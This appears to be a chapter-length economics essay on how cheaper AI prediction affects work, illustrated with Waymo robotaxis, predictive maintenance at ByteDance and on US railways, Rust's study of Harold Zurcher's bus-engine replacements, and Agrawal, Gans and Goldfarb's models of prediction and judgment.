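It also comes to about 1,760 stops a day. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg estimates of more than 2,100 Waymo cars in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas at the start of September, so the average car needed help less than once a day. These figures don't include staffing, but if each stop took five minutes of one person's time, a day's stops would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts. The company would need more people than that, since somebody has to be free whenever a car gets stuck.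 Even several times that number would be a small fraction of the drivers that a conventional taxi fleet of the same size employs. However, the rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so for now the remote work is growing along with the driving.

Waymo's service has grown quickly. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier and its highest monthly total there. That month it also opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Access was gradual at first, but by mid-October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a car (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi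 coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo's cars in California had 201 collisions in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, although they drove 18% further. The collision rate fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable figures. Part of the drop could reflect more driving without passengers, but Hubbard finds that collisions per ride also fell, by about 29%.

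Comparing this with human drivers is harder. In *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb says self-driving models are imperfect but "better than human". The regulator's rate alone isn't enough to confirm that, because it includes every contact, however slight, and people don't report every scraped bumper. A fair comparison would need crashes of the same severity on similar roads. Goldfarb adds that he still drove to work that day, partly because of Canadian law, so a machine that drives better than people doesn't replace them until the law allows it.

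Waymo also chooses where its cars go, which makes the job easier than a human driver's. In 2026 it kept them off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. This is a form of Autor's environmental control, like putting a robot behind a fence. The company keeps its cars within an approved area and can take them off a whole type of road.

The savings are also smaller than one would expect from the number of rides. In the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was positioning cars for new areas. An empty robotaxi has no driver to pay, but it still uses energy, wears out and sometimes needs remote help.

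### Where there are fewer surprises

In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that cars on public roads still needed some human supervision because of edge cases, rare situations that the training data cover poorly. They contrasted public roads with mines and warehouses, where automation was already widespread.

Rio Tinto mines iron ore in the Pilbara, a very hot region of Australia more than 1,000 miles from the nearest major city. Truck drivers are expensive to employ there. The company first had people drive the trucks remotely from Perth, then in 2016 introduced dozens of self-driving trucks. AI predicts road hazards and coordinates the trucks. In warehouses, much of the automation came before machine learning and used vehicles on dedicated tracks. More recently, robots have begun to predict the best routes and avoid collisions by themselves, so nobody has to plan the routes.

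Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to edge cases. A mine has no cyclists or children chasing a ball, and the company decides who may enter. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Pilbara example makes edge cases look more important than they are. Drivers there are unusually expensive, so automation would have paid off sooner than in a city even if the roads had been equally unpredictable. The warehouse is a better test, and engineers there had already removed most of the surprises by laying tracks.

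In both places, better prediction let companies take people out of driving decisions altogether. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that jobs are most likely to disappear when prediction is the main obstacle to automating them. On city streets, more accurate prediction has moved people from the driver's seat to a remote desk, where they handle whatever the software can't.

### The taxi driver's map

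Steering is only one of the predictions in a taxi driver's job. Another is the quickest route. Machines took that over much earlier, and this hurt the London taxi drivers who had memorised the city. An app such as Waze finds the best route in current traffic, which drivers cannot do from memory if the traffic has changed. Agrawal and colleagues note that the taxi drivers were as skilled as ever, but Uber could now compete with them using drivers who had never studied for the Knowledge, the test that London's licensed taxi drivers must pass.

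Navigation apps automated route prediction and left the rest of the job, including the driving, to people. This hurt taxi drivers whose advantage was knowing the streets and helped people who could drive but didn't know them. Agrawal and colleagues give no figures for how much the taxi drivers lost.

Route-finding apps made ordinary drivers more useful by predicting routes cheaply, but drivers become unnecessary once software can also cheaply predict what to do at the wheel. Some companies are involved in both changes. According to Herger's list, Waymo offers driverless rides through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, with more than 500 cars between the two cities. The drivers who gained from these apps may therefore have had their advantage for only about a decade, although Waymo's fleet is still small compared with the number of people who drive for a living.

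In the Justified Posteriors interview, the hosts asked Goldfarb what *Prediction Machines* got wrong. Goldfarb answered that self-driving cars and trucks now seemed imminent, but that "it certainly took a lot longer than we expected back in 2018". Goldfarb also had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems.

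## What changes when equipment is inspected on a prediction instead of a schedule?

In maintenance, cheaper prediction mostly changes which machines people look at, and when. Machines in a factory or depot often show signs of trouble well before they fail. A worn bearing may run hot for days, which leaves time for software to raise an alarm and a mechanic to decide what to do. A car that predicts a crash, by contrast, has to brake by itself because a warning would come too late for a person to act.

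Mechanics made these predictions themselves long before machine learning, and economists know one of them unusually well.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he decided for each bus whether to keep the engine and fix parts as they failed, or replace it with one that the company's workshop had rebuilt. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) used ten years of his records to infer the reasoning behind these choices.

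Replacing the engine of one of the newer buses cost about $9,500 in labour and parts. Waiting put off that expense, but an old engine costs more to maintain and may leave passengers stranded. Rust wrote the expected monthly cost of running an engine that has done *x* miles as

$$c(x) = m(x) + \mu(x)\,b(x)$$

Here *m* is the cost of normal maintenance and running, μ is the chance of an unexpected failure, and *b* is the cost of a failure in towing, repairs and lost goodwill. In the economists' terms, μ is a prediction and *b* is a judgment. Rust had no records of breakdowns or running costs, so he could estimate only the total. Two superintendents could make identical choices, one because breakdowns seemed likely and the other because they seemed costly. Software trained to imitate Zurcher would also have combined the chance of a breakdown with its cost, without separating them.

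Zurcher replaced bus engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. In the basic version of Rust's model, where Zurcher knows only each bus's mileage, the best policy is to replace every engine at the same mileage. Rust inferred from the wide range that Zurcher was also going by other signs of each bus's condition, and built a second model that allows for information missing from the records. In that model, the chance of a replacement in any given month rises slowly with mileage and levels off at about 7%. Rust asked Zurcher which of several curves looked most like the real decisions, and Zurcher chose the ones that levelled off like this.

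The estimates also explain why Zurcher replaced engines on the newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier than on an older group, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. According to the model, Zurcher expected the monthly cost of a newer bus to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, compared with $1.70 for an older one. At 300,000 miles, a newer bus would therefore cost $225 a month more to run than the same bus with a new engine.

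Rust also found that a model of a planner who considers future costs fit the choices better than a model of one who compares only this month's costs. *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, a later replication, resolved some discrepancies in the data and got essentially the same test results.

Zurcher had no sensors, but he already decided bus by bus. This affects how much a company can expect to gain from prediction software, which may be replacing an experienced mechanic's guess rather than a rigid schedule.

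### How software predicts a fault

Engineers who build predictive maintenance systems record temperature, vibration, power use and similar readings, match them with the repair log, and train a model to estimate the chance that a machine will fail within a given time. If they use images, they train the model on photographs that inspectors have marked as sound or cracked. Both methods require many examples of past failures. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) states that the benefits of machine learning in maintenance depend on large and detailed datasets.

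*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, a system that predicts faults in GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. One failing chip can stall a job that depends on thousands of others. Heat can be a sign of a fault, but healthy chips also run hot when they are working hard, so Falcon compares each chip with its neighbours, up to eight chips in the same machine that are doing the same task at the same time. If all of them are hot, the work is probably the cause, but if one is much hotter than the rest, it may be faulty.

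To train Falcon, the researchers labeled each stretch of readings by whether staff opened a repair ticket for a particular fault within the next six hours. They trained a separate model for each kind of fault, because overheating shows up in steady temperature readings and memory faults in sudden bursts of errors. Falcon raises an alert only if several recent scores are above a cut-off, and then sends no more alerts about that chip for a while so that one problem doesn't produce dozens.

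ByteDance ran a version of the system for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. It raised 50 alerts, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. The company keeps its total number of failures confidential, so we don't know how many the system missed, but it was probably a fair number because the engineers deliberately set a high cut-off for alerts. For each alert, staff have to move work off the suspect machine, run diagnostics and stress tests, and sometimes inspect it by hand.

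New York's subway operator, the MTA (2025), tested a prototype in which Google fixed ordinary smartphones to subway cars to pick up sound and vibration from the track. Inspectors then walked to each place the software flagged. A Google vice president said the system had identified 92% of the defect locations that inspectors found. The MTA gave no count of false alarms, and without one the figure means little, since software that flagged every yard of track would score 100%. The figure also leaves out any defects the inspectors missed.

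### When an inspection is worth its cost

Like the recruiter deciding whom to interview, a company that uses one of these systems needs a cut-off that reflects its costs. Suppose that an inspection costs *c*, a breakdown costs *L*, and inspecting a machine that is about to fail always prevents the breakdown. If *p* is the chance that the machine is about to fail, leaving it alone costs *pL* on average. Inspecting it costs *c* for certain. Inspection is therefore the cheaper choice when

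$$pL > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If an inspection costs $2,000 and a breakdown costs $50,000, the cut-off is 4%. (If inspections prevented only half the breakdowns, it would be 8%.)

Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, 10 of which are about to fail. Without a prediction, each machine has a 1% chance of being one of the 10. That is below the 4% at which an inspection is worth its cost, so the company does best to inspect nothing and accept breakdowns costing $500,000. Inspecting every machine would cost $2,000,000.

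Suppose software flags 48 machines and 8 of them are about to fail. A flagged machine has a 17% chance of failing, well above the cut-off, and an unflagged one has a chance of about 0.2%, well below it, so the company should inspect only the flagged machines. The inspections cost $96,000 and the two failures the software missed cost $100,000, for a total of $196,000.

The same 48 flags are worth following at some breakdown costs and not at others:

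| Cost of one breakdown | Cut-off | Inspect nothing | Inspect everything | Inspect flagged machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $116,000 |
| $50,000 | 4% | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $196,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.2% | $10,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,096,000 |

If a breakdown costs $10,000, the company loses money by inspecting the flagged machines, because it spends $96,000 to prevent eight breakdowns that would have cost $80,000. If a breakdown costs $1,000,000, the company should inspect every machine, because the two failures the flags miss would cost more than the extra inspections. Inspecting just the flagged machines is the best policy only when a breakdown costs between $12,000 and $952,000. As with the yogurt forecast, the prediction stays the same, but the best policy depends on what a breakdown costs.

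Accuracy, the usual way to score such software, is a poor guide to its usefulness. The software in the example is wrong about 42 machines out of 1,000, so it is 95.8% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but useless. *Decision-Aware Multi-Horizon Fault Prediction for Photovoltaic Inverters*, a paper on equipment in solar power plants, notes that many evaluations focus on accuracy and similar scores without checking how alarms would work in practice.

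Five in six of the flags are false, which is normal even for good software when failures are rare. *PumpSpectra*, a 2025 study of a fault detector for water pumps, reports a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Among 990 healthy machines, that would be about 38 false alarms, close to the 40 in the example. A mechanic who finds nothing wrong five times out of six may stop taking alarms seriously, even if they are still worth checking.

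The cut-off can also change which software is better. Sun and colleagues tested Falcon on past data against other methods, including an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences of readings. For one type of memory fault, their percentages imply that Falcon caught 11 of 26 failures with 7 false alarms, and that the LSTM caught 23 with 44 false alarms. On the researchers' combined score, the two methods are almost level, at 0.500 and 0.495. A company using the LSTM would catch 12 more failures but handle 49 more alarms in total, which is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about four times as much as an alarm. Falcon also gives staff much more time to plan, because its typical warning came 22 hours before the repair ticket and the LSTM's came less than three hours before.

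### Why railways still send people to look

American railways are close to the bottom row of the table, because a derailment can cost far more than an inspection. Federal rules require people to look over the busier lines twice a week, whatever the track's condition. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* dates these rules to 1971. Railways also run instruments over the track to measure its geometry, such as the distance between the rails.

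The railways' trade association asked to reduce visual inspections to twice a month if the instruments ran every month. In December 2025 the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), allowed a reduction to once a week, for five years. If the instruments find more than two defects per 100 miles that are bad enough to require slower trains, the railway must go back to two visual inspections a week until the figure falls. A second limit, of 0.1 per 100 miles, applies to the most serious defects. The trade association wanted the twice-weekly inspections to return only after two bad months in a row, but the regulator refused because of the risk of derailments.

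This is still a schedule, but it now depends on a measurement, which gives railways a reason to influence that measurement. The regulator warned them not to reduce the number of recorded defects by imposing a speed limit just before a test run and then lifting it without doing any repairs.

Senator Gillibrand's office (2025) published a letter in which senators accepted that automated systems are better at finding geometry defects, but argued that visual inspections may find other safety problems. Track inspectors made a similar point about switches. If an instrument can't detect a type of fault, a clean reading doesn't change the chance of that fault or whether it meets the threshold for sending someone to look.

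The railway CSX planned to start using the waiver on 1 July 2026 on more than 3,000 miles of route, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a notice from the track workers' union BMWE. CSX grouped all 40 of its stretches of line to calculate defects, so good stretches can hide a bad one in the average. If the average exceeds the limit, though, CSX has to resume the old schedule on all 40.

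### Schedules, spare parts and the 2022 model

The table treats prediction as an alternative to inspecting everything or nothing. Most companies already take precautions against breakdowns, and *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) models how these precautions affect their interest in AI. The paper distinguishes following a rule, which means doing the same thing whatever the conditions, from making a decision, which means acting on a prediction of the conditions. Companies can keep following a rule if they make its mistakes rarer, which the paper calls protection, or less harmful, which it calls insurance.

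Their examples are mostly fires, farm hedges and shops' stocks of clothes, but maintenance fits just as well. Servicing every machine every six months is a rule that also protects the company by making breakdowns less likely. A shelf of spare parts is insurance. It doesn't prevent breakdowns, but it gets a machine running again in an hour instead of a week.

In the model, a company earns *R* when its action suits the state of the machine and a smaller amount *r* when it doesn't. The machine is in its usual, healthy state with probability *p*, so without a prediction the company always leaves it running. Protection raises *p* by *x*, and insurance raises *r* by Δ. A prediction is right with probability *e*, and using it costs λ, which includes the effort of paying attention to it. In their general model of judgment, the economists ask who works out the payoffs; here they take them as known.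 If a company already has its precautions in place, it gains from adopting prediction when

$$(e - p - x)(R - r - \Delta) \ge \lambda$$

The first bracket is how much more often the company chooses the right action with the prediction than with the rule. The second is how much it gains by choosing the right action.

Suppose a machine is healthy in 80% of months, the prediction is right 95% of the time, a wrong action costs $10,000, and the prediction costs $400 per machine per month. For a company with no regular servicing or spare parts, prediction reduces wrong actions from 20% of months to 5%, which saves 0.15 × $10,000, or $1,500 a month before the fee. If regular servicing has already raised the share of healthy months to 90%, the saving falls to $500. If the company has no servicing but keeps spare parts that cut the cost of each mistake by $4,000, the saving is $900. Prediction is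 worth buying in all three cases. With both servicing and spare parts, the saving is 0.05 × $6,000, or $300, which is less than the fee, so the company should not buy it.

The answer could be different for a new factory considering the same software, because it hasn't yet paid for the precautions. If it relied on prediction alone, it would lose $500 a month to mistakes and pay $400 for the software. If it relied on servicing and spare parts instead, it would lose $600 a month to mistakes and pay for those precautions. Prediction alone is cheaper if the precautions cost more than $300 a month.

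In the model, a company that uses AI needs fewer spare parts only if the prediction is right more often than the servicing schedule was. A company that replaces its schedule with a mediocre prediction saves the cost of servicing but may make more mistakes than before, in which case it has more use for spare parts.

Precautions can also hide the problem. The economists' example is an airport terminal whose shops and restaurants make waiting so comfortable that few people ask why passengers have to arrive so early. Similarly, a manager whose machines rarely break down may see nothing to predict. Scheduled servicing also creates an obstacle that the model leaves out, because it prevents the failures that software would need to learn from. The recruiter's records have a similar gap, since they cover only the people the company hired.

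The economists also prove that replacing a rule with predictions becomes less attractive when the cost rises for a mistake that the existing rule prevents. Their conclusion that higher stakes make companies less likely to adopt predictions is too general. A company that inspects everything never misses a failure, so the more a missed failure costs, the more reason it has to keep inspecting everything. For a company that inspects nothing, a higher breakdown cost is a reason to start using predictions, as the first two rows of the table show.

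### Adding an alarm or changing the workshop

A company can use fault predictions without changing anything else. Its mechanics keep to their six-month schedule and also visit a machine between services whenever the software raises an alarm. *Power and Prediction* calls this a point solution. The company pays for the software and the extra visits, but prevents only the few breakdowns that the schedule would have missed.

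To gain more from prediction, the firm has to drop or stretch the schedule, which affects everyone who relied on it. With fixed service dates, the stores clerk knows which parts to order and the production manager knows which days to leave free. The economists call the disruption from replacing a rule with predictions the AI bullwhip effect. In the example with regular servicing, the predictions lead the firm to stop the machine in 14% of months, including some when nothing is wrong. A clerk who assumes the machine will keep running would be unprepared for each stop.

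In the model, the company can either pay for better communication, so that the clerk learns of each alarm in time, or hold more parts in case the clerk doesn't. In one version of it, where one person sets prices and another chooses quantities, the company holds more stock after adopting AI than before.

At ByteDance, an alert leads to moving the work, testing the machine, and then repairing it or returning it to service. This is easier because a computing job can move to another chip. A factory that depends on a single furnace has to stop production to check it, so each false alarm is more disruptive and the cut-off for an alert has to be higher.

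### Have companies gained from it?

In Rotman Insights Hub's *Artificial intelligence will change how we work. Is your workforce ready?* (2024), Goldfarb says that most companies are doing what they always did and "trying to do it a little bit better", and that the gains don't cover the cost of data and training. The model would lead one to expect this of companies that add predictions to an old process. But this is the opinion of someone who helped develop the model, and weak predictions would explain the poor returns just as well, as they would the modest gains of 2021.

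The American armed forces are a useful case because they have schedules and rules for almost everything. *Military Readiness* (2022), from the US government's audit office, GAO, reports that officials credited predictive maintenance with possibly preventing accidents on Apache helicopters and Super Hornet jets. But the officials acknowledged that their examples came from limited experience, and the services generally had no measures for evaluating the results. In *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?*, Cohen (2022) reports that some units were getting permission to order spare parts before anything broke, and that some troops could get waivers to use the time they saved on maintenance backlogs elsewhere.

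Both changes support the economists' point about coordination. A warning that a part will fail next week is worth much less if nobody is allowed to order the part until it fails. The case gives weaker support to their explanation of slow adoption. In their model, a well-protected organisation rejects prediction because it has little to gain. The auditors thought the services had a lot to gain but were held back by culture and poor planning. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without measurements.

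Industrial studies often estimate savings instead of measuring them. *Attention-enhanced spatiotemporal deep learning for predictive maintenance in oil and gas assets* reports a few early warnings on real equipment and values the avoided downtime at an assumed $3,000 an hour. The *PumpSpectra* study estimates that its detector helped avoid $150,000 of costs in one incident. These estimates are only as reliable as the assumed cost of a breakdown, which also determines whether the warnings are worth acting on.

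The 2022 paper contains no data from companies. It suggests comparing how spending on protection and insurance changes at companies that adopt AI with how it changes at similar companies that don't. The railway waiver will provide something close to this. Railways that use it must report their inspections, defects and derailments every month, and the regulator will publish the reports. The regulator has said that a railway that keeps inspecting as often as before can't use its results as evidence that fewer inspections are safe. After the first year, it will consider whether to allow a further reduction in inspections.

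## When does cheaper prediction replace people, and when does it make their work more valuable?

Software that predicts engine faults leaves the repair to a mechanic, but London taxi drivers lost their main advantage to software that predicts the best route. Agrawal and colleagues explain such differences by listing four ways cheaper prediction directly affects demand for labour. One piece of software can have several of these effects at once.

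A machine can replace people who make predictions. Blue J Legal sells software that predicts how a court would apply tax law to a given set of facts. For example, a court will probably count profits from shares as business income if someone trades several times a day, and as capital gains if the person holds the shares for decades. For the many cases in between, a lawyer would normally search for similar ones and estimate the result. The software makes that estimate from past judgments, with 90% accuracy according to the company, but the lawyer still decides what to do with it.

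Cheaper prediction can also make it worthwhile to automate the decision. The economists give the example of car control, where a machine can brake in time on a warning that would come too late for a driver.

In other kinds of work, a better prediction helps the person who decides. The economists' example is a probe for brain surgeons made by ODS Medical. It predicts whether tissue is cancerous with more than 90% accuracy. Surgeons used to rely on scans from before the operation, and often removed healthy tissue to be sure of getting the whole tumour. With the probe, they remove less healthy tissue and leave less cancer behind. Because the probe doesn't make machines better at surgery, it makes the surgeon's work more valuable.

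Finally, prediction can create new decisions, because people follow a rule when they know too little to do better. Google used AI from its DeepMind unit to decide how to run the air conditioners in its data centres. The 2019 paper puts the saving at 40% of energy use, but in the DeepMind post it cites, the 40% is a cut in the cooling bill, and cooling is only part of a data centre's energy use. New decisions don't necessarily create jobs. Here software made them, and the economists admitted that they had few real examples of new tasks. Their other candidates were speculative, such as moving satellites out of the path of debris, or advising diabetes patients on food and exercise from predictions of their blood sugar.

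Better prediction can also increase demand for workers indirectly. When eBay improved its machine translation, trade on the platform rose by 17.5%, and people presumably did much of the extra work of making, packing and shipping the goods. Atomwise predicts which molecules are likely to bind to a protein, so laboratory tests succeed more often. That could lead drug companies to run more tests and hire more people to do them.

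Agrawal and colleagues don't try to add these effects up. They looked at several hundred AI start-ups through the Creative Destruction Lab and found very few whose products clearly replaced workers. This is weak evidence, because founders have good reasons to avoid describing their products that way. To say which effect will dominate in a particular kind of work, they needed a model of how people use predictions.

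### A safe action and a risky one

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a person who chooses between a safe action and a risky one. In slides for a workshop that year, Agrawal and colleagues apply the model to a doctor whose patient has a suspicious mass. The safe action is an invasive procedure, which is unpleasant but settles whether the mass is cancer. The risky action is to wait, which is better if the mass is harmless and much worse if it is not.

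The safe action is always worth *S*. The risky one is worth *R* in the good state and *r* in the bad state, with *R* > *S* > *r*, and the two states are equally likely. In the model, the average of *R* and *r* is less than *S*, so a person who knows nothing about the state chooses the safe action.

Now add a machine that reveals the state with probability *e* and otherwise gives no information. If it reveals the good state, the person takes the risky action and gets *R*. In every other case the person plays safe and gets *S*. The good state comes up half the time, so the expected payoff is

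$$\frac{e}{2}R + \left(1-\frac{e}{2}\right)S$$

Suppose that *R* is 100, *r* is −60 and *S* is 40. Without a prediction, waiting yields 20 on average, so the doctor operates and gets 40. With a machine that always reveals the state, the doctor gets 100 half the time and 40 the other half, an average of 70. If the machine reveals the state half the time, the average is 55.

People with better predictions therefore take more risks, and their results are better on average but vary more. If the machine can be wrong, some of those results will be bad. Suppose it predicts that the mass is harmless and is right with probability *a*. Waiting is then worth 100*a* − 60(1 − *a*), which exceeds 40 only if *a* is above 62.5%. The payoffs determine this cut-off, as they do the threshold for inspecting a machine.

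### Good news and bad news

The doctor may notice things about a patient that nobody could have written into the software. One patient may be a professional singer whose voice the procedure would put at risk, so avoiding it is worth more than usual. Another may be so frightened that weeks of waiting would be miserable even if the mass is harmless. In the model, judgment is the ability to spot such details. The singer's career is a hidden opportunity, which raises the value of the risky action (waiting) in the good state (a harmless mass), and the other patient's fear is a hidden cost, which lowers that value by the same amount.

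Suppose there is a 40% chance of a hidden factor, equally likely to be an opportunity that raises the 100 to 180 or a cost that lowers it to 20.

Without a prediction, the doctor would operate. Spotting a hidden cost of waiting doesn't change that decision, but spotting an opportunity does, because waiting is then worth 180 in the good state and −60 in the bad one, an average of 60. That is 20 better than operating. Opportunities arise in 20% of cases, so always spotting them is worth an average of 4 per patient.

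If the machine has shown that the mass is harmless, the doctor plans to wait. Spotting an opportunity doesn't change that plan, but spotting a cost does, because waiting is worth only 20 to the frightened patient and operating is worth 40. The gain is again 20, and it occurs in 20% of the cases where the mass is harmless. Those are half of all cases, so always spotting costs is worth 2 per patient.

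If *c* is the chance of spotting a hidden cost and *o* the chance of spotting a hidden opportunity, the expected payoff is

$$e(70 + 2c) + (1-e)(40 + 4o)$$

| How often the machine reveals the state | Payoff without judgment | Gain from always spotting costs | Gain from always spotting opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Half the time | 55 | 1 | 2 |
| Always | 70 | 2 | 0 |

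Better prediction makes it more valuable to spot costs and less valuable to spot opportunities. The economists compare this with Ben Bernanke's "bad news principle" for investment, under which delaying a project to learn more is worthwhile only if the company might learn something that would make it cancel.

The popular claim that judgment gains value as prediction gets cheaper holds only for some kinds of judgment. If a lender refuses most applicants because it can't tell who will repay, a loan officer who can spot the good borrowers among them is valuable. Once software can identify those borrowers, the lender has less use for that skill and more use for someone who notices why an applicant with an excellent score should be refused.

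Many people are about equally good at both. In the example, their judgment is worth 4 per patient without the machine and 2 with a perfect one, so the machine halves its value. Agrawal and colleagues show that prediction raises the value of such all-round judgment only if

$$S - r > 2(R - S)$$

The condition holds when the loss from a risk that goes wrong is more than twice the gain from one that goes right. The size of the hidden change makes no difference. In the example the loss is 100 and the gain is 60, so the condition fails. If the bad outcome were −90 instead of −60, the loss would be 130, so the condition would hold and a perfect machine would raise the value of all-round judgment from 1 to 2.

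These results also depend on people choosing the safe option when they don't know the state. Suppose the bad outcome is 0, so that waiting averages 50 and the doctor waits by default. Spotting hidden costs is then worth 6 without a machine, because it stops the doctor from waiting when waiting averages only 10. With a perfect machine, it is worth 2. In jobs where people already take the risk by default, cheaper prediction can therefore reduce the value of spotting hidden costs too.

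### Judgment as finding the next improvement

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) conclude the opposite, that tools such as computers and AI always raise the value of being able to spot opportunities.

The two papers disagree because they mean different things by an opportunity. The 2025 model is about someone who improves a piece of work step by step, such as a product designer. At each step the designer has a chance γ of seeing something to improve, and stops on failing to see anything. If each improvement is worth *M* after subtracting the effort it takes, the expected value of the whole process is

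$$\frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose design software raises *M* from 10 to 15. For a designer who sees the next improvement half the time, the total rises from 10 to 15. For one who sees it 80% of the time, it rises from 40 to 60, a gain four times as large. In the 2018 model, an opportunity matters because it justifies a gamble the person would otherwise avoid, and a good prediction removes the need to gamble. In the 2025 model, each opportunity is more work worth doing, and the software makes that work easier. The 2018 model better describes a doctor choosing whether to operate, while the 2025 model better describes a designer or a writer.

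The 2025 paper also considers payoff judgment, its term for knowing what to do with a result. A diagnosis is worth little to a doctor who doesn't know how to treat the disease, so a tool that improves diagnosis is worth most to doctors who do. However, people put in less effort when they have a tool. If a doctor's effort falls so far that diagnoses are less reliable than without the tool, better payoff judgment makes the tool less valuable, though it may still be worth having for the effort it saves.

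In this model, skill at carrying out the work loses value because the tool does more of the work. Weaker workers gain most, and wage gaps can narrow at first. As the tool improves, differences in the ability to spot opportunities matter more and the gaps widen again, if workers differed enough in practical skill to begin with. The economists suggest that studies in which AI narrows the gaps between workers may reflect the early phase. That could be right, but nobody can test it until the gaps start to widen.

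They also argue that better tools can make full automation less attractive. To automate a task, a company has to fix the judgment in advance, and an automated system will miss some improvements that a person would see. Suppose a person sees the next improvement 80% of the time and the automated system 70%, and each stops at the first miss. The person makes four improvements on average and the system 2.3, so the system has to gain about 71% more from each one to break even. A better tool increases the person's gain from each improvement, so the system then has to gain even more. But this argument assumes that the automated system stays the same while the person's tool gets better. Advances in AI usually improve both, and we can't tell from the model which will improve faster.

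### When thinking takes time

In the models above, people either spot things or they don't. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues instead treat judgment as a process that takes time. The person doesn't know at first whether the risky action is a good idea in each state and has to think it through one state at a time, and every delay makes the decision worth less.

Suppose the payoffs are still 100, −60 and 40, and the two states are equally likely. In each state, the risky action is equally likely to yield 100 or −60. A person's skill is the share of the decision's value that remains after they spend time thinking about one state, so someone with a skill of 0.8 loses a fifth of the value by doing so.

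A prediction has no value to someone who never thinks about payoffs. They learn which state is coming but not the risky action's payoff in that state, so its average payoff is still 20 and the safe action is still better.

With both a prediction and judgment, the person needs to think only about the state that is coming. Half the time the risky action yields 100, and otherwise the person takes the safe 40, so the average is 70 times the person's skill. Without a prediction, the person can think about one state and gamble on the other, or think about both. Either way, they may waste time on a state that never arises. The table shows the best a person can do in each case.

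| Skill | Best payoff without a prediction | Best payoff with a perfect prediction | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 56 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 46.35 | 63 | 16.65 |
| 1.0 | 55 | 70 | 15 |

The prediction's value rises with skill until skill reaches about 0.86, where the prediction is worth 17, and then falls. Prediction and judgment are therefore complements up to that level and substitutes above it. Highly skilled people think about both states when they have no prediction, so extra skill helps them twice, but with a prediction it helps them only once.

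Agrawal and colleagues summarise this by saying that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment isn't too difficult". That fits the low end of the skill scale, where someone with a skill of 0.5 does best not to think at all, even with a prediction. But the limit they prove is at the high end, where judgment is easy. That limit is mild in this example, since even a perfect judge gains 15 from the prediction.

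Most readers have taken the broader message that AI will increase the demand for judgment. The economist Andrea Prat reaches this conclusion in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), using the example of a university that chooses students with AI. Software trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades fairly well, but the university also wants graduates who will add to its reputation and support its finances, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to those goals. The better the software gets at predicting grades, the more the university gains from working out what it wants. Prat adds that applicants will change what they do once they learn how the software chooses, which the model leaves out. The university therefore also has to judge how they will respond, and it has no data on that.

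Judgment is also hard to specify in a contract. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that companies will therefore rely more on subjective performance reviews. Prat suggests that organisations should reward their leaders for judgment rather than prediction as AI gets cheaper. It is easier to assess a university president on students' grades than on the university's long-term reputation, but grades may be a poor measure of how well the university serves its purpose.

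The two early models have opposite implications for software design. In the 2018 model, if people are good at spotting hidden costs, it can be better for the machine to predict more often, even if less reliably. In the companion model, better judgment makes accuracy more important than frequency. Both results can be correct because the models define judgment differently, but a company would need to know which kind of judgment its staff use before applying either.

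### Common, middling and unpredictable situations

Agrawal and colleagues question economists' common assumption that machines will take over simple tasks and leave complicated ones to people. They argue that a machine can also handle a situation that nobody understands, as long as someone has told it what to do by default.

They order situations by how often they arise. People have learned the best response to each of the common ones, so a company can program it. Nobody has worked out responses to the less common ones, but software can still recognise them, so a person can decide what to do when one arises. The rarest ones are unpredictable, and the best anyone can do is take a safe default action, which a machine can also take.

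Factory software might order a new filter whenever it detects a clogged one. It might report an unusual vibration to a mechanic, who decides whether to stop the machine. If the readings match nothing on record, it might shut the machine down.

With the companion model's payoffs, a situation yields 70 on average if the right response is programmed, 56 if a mechanic with a skill of 0.8 works it out, and 40 if the machine takes the default. Suppose 60% of situations are common and programmed, 30% are middling and go to the mechanic, and 10% are unpredictable and get the default. The average payoff is then 62.8. If better software can recognise half of the unpredictable situations, the mechanic's share rises to 35% and the payoff to 63.6. If engineers instead learn how to program the response to a third of the middling situations, the mechanic's share falls to 20% and the payoff rises to 64.2.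 AI can do both at once, so its effect on the mechanic's work depends on which change is larger. As people handle more middling situations, they also create a record that engineers may be able to use to program the response, which is one way machines might come to learn judgment.

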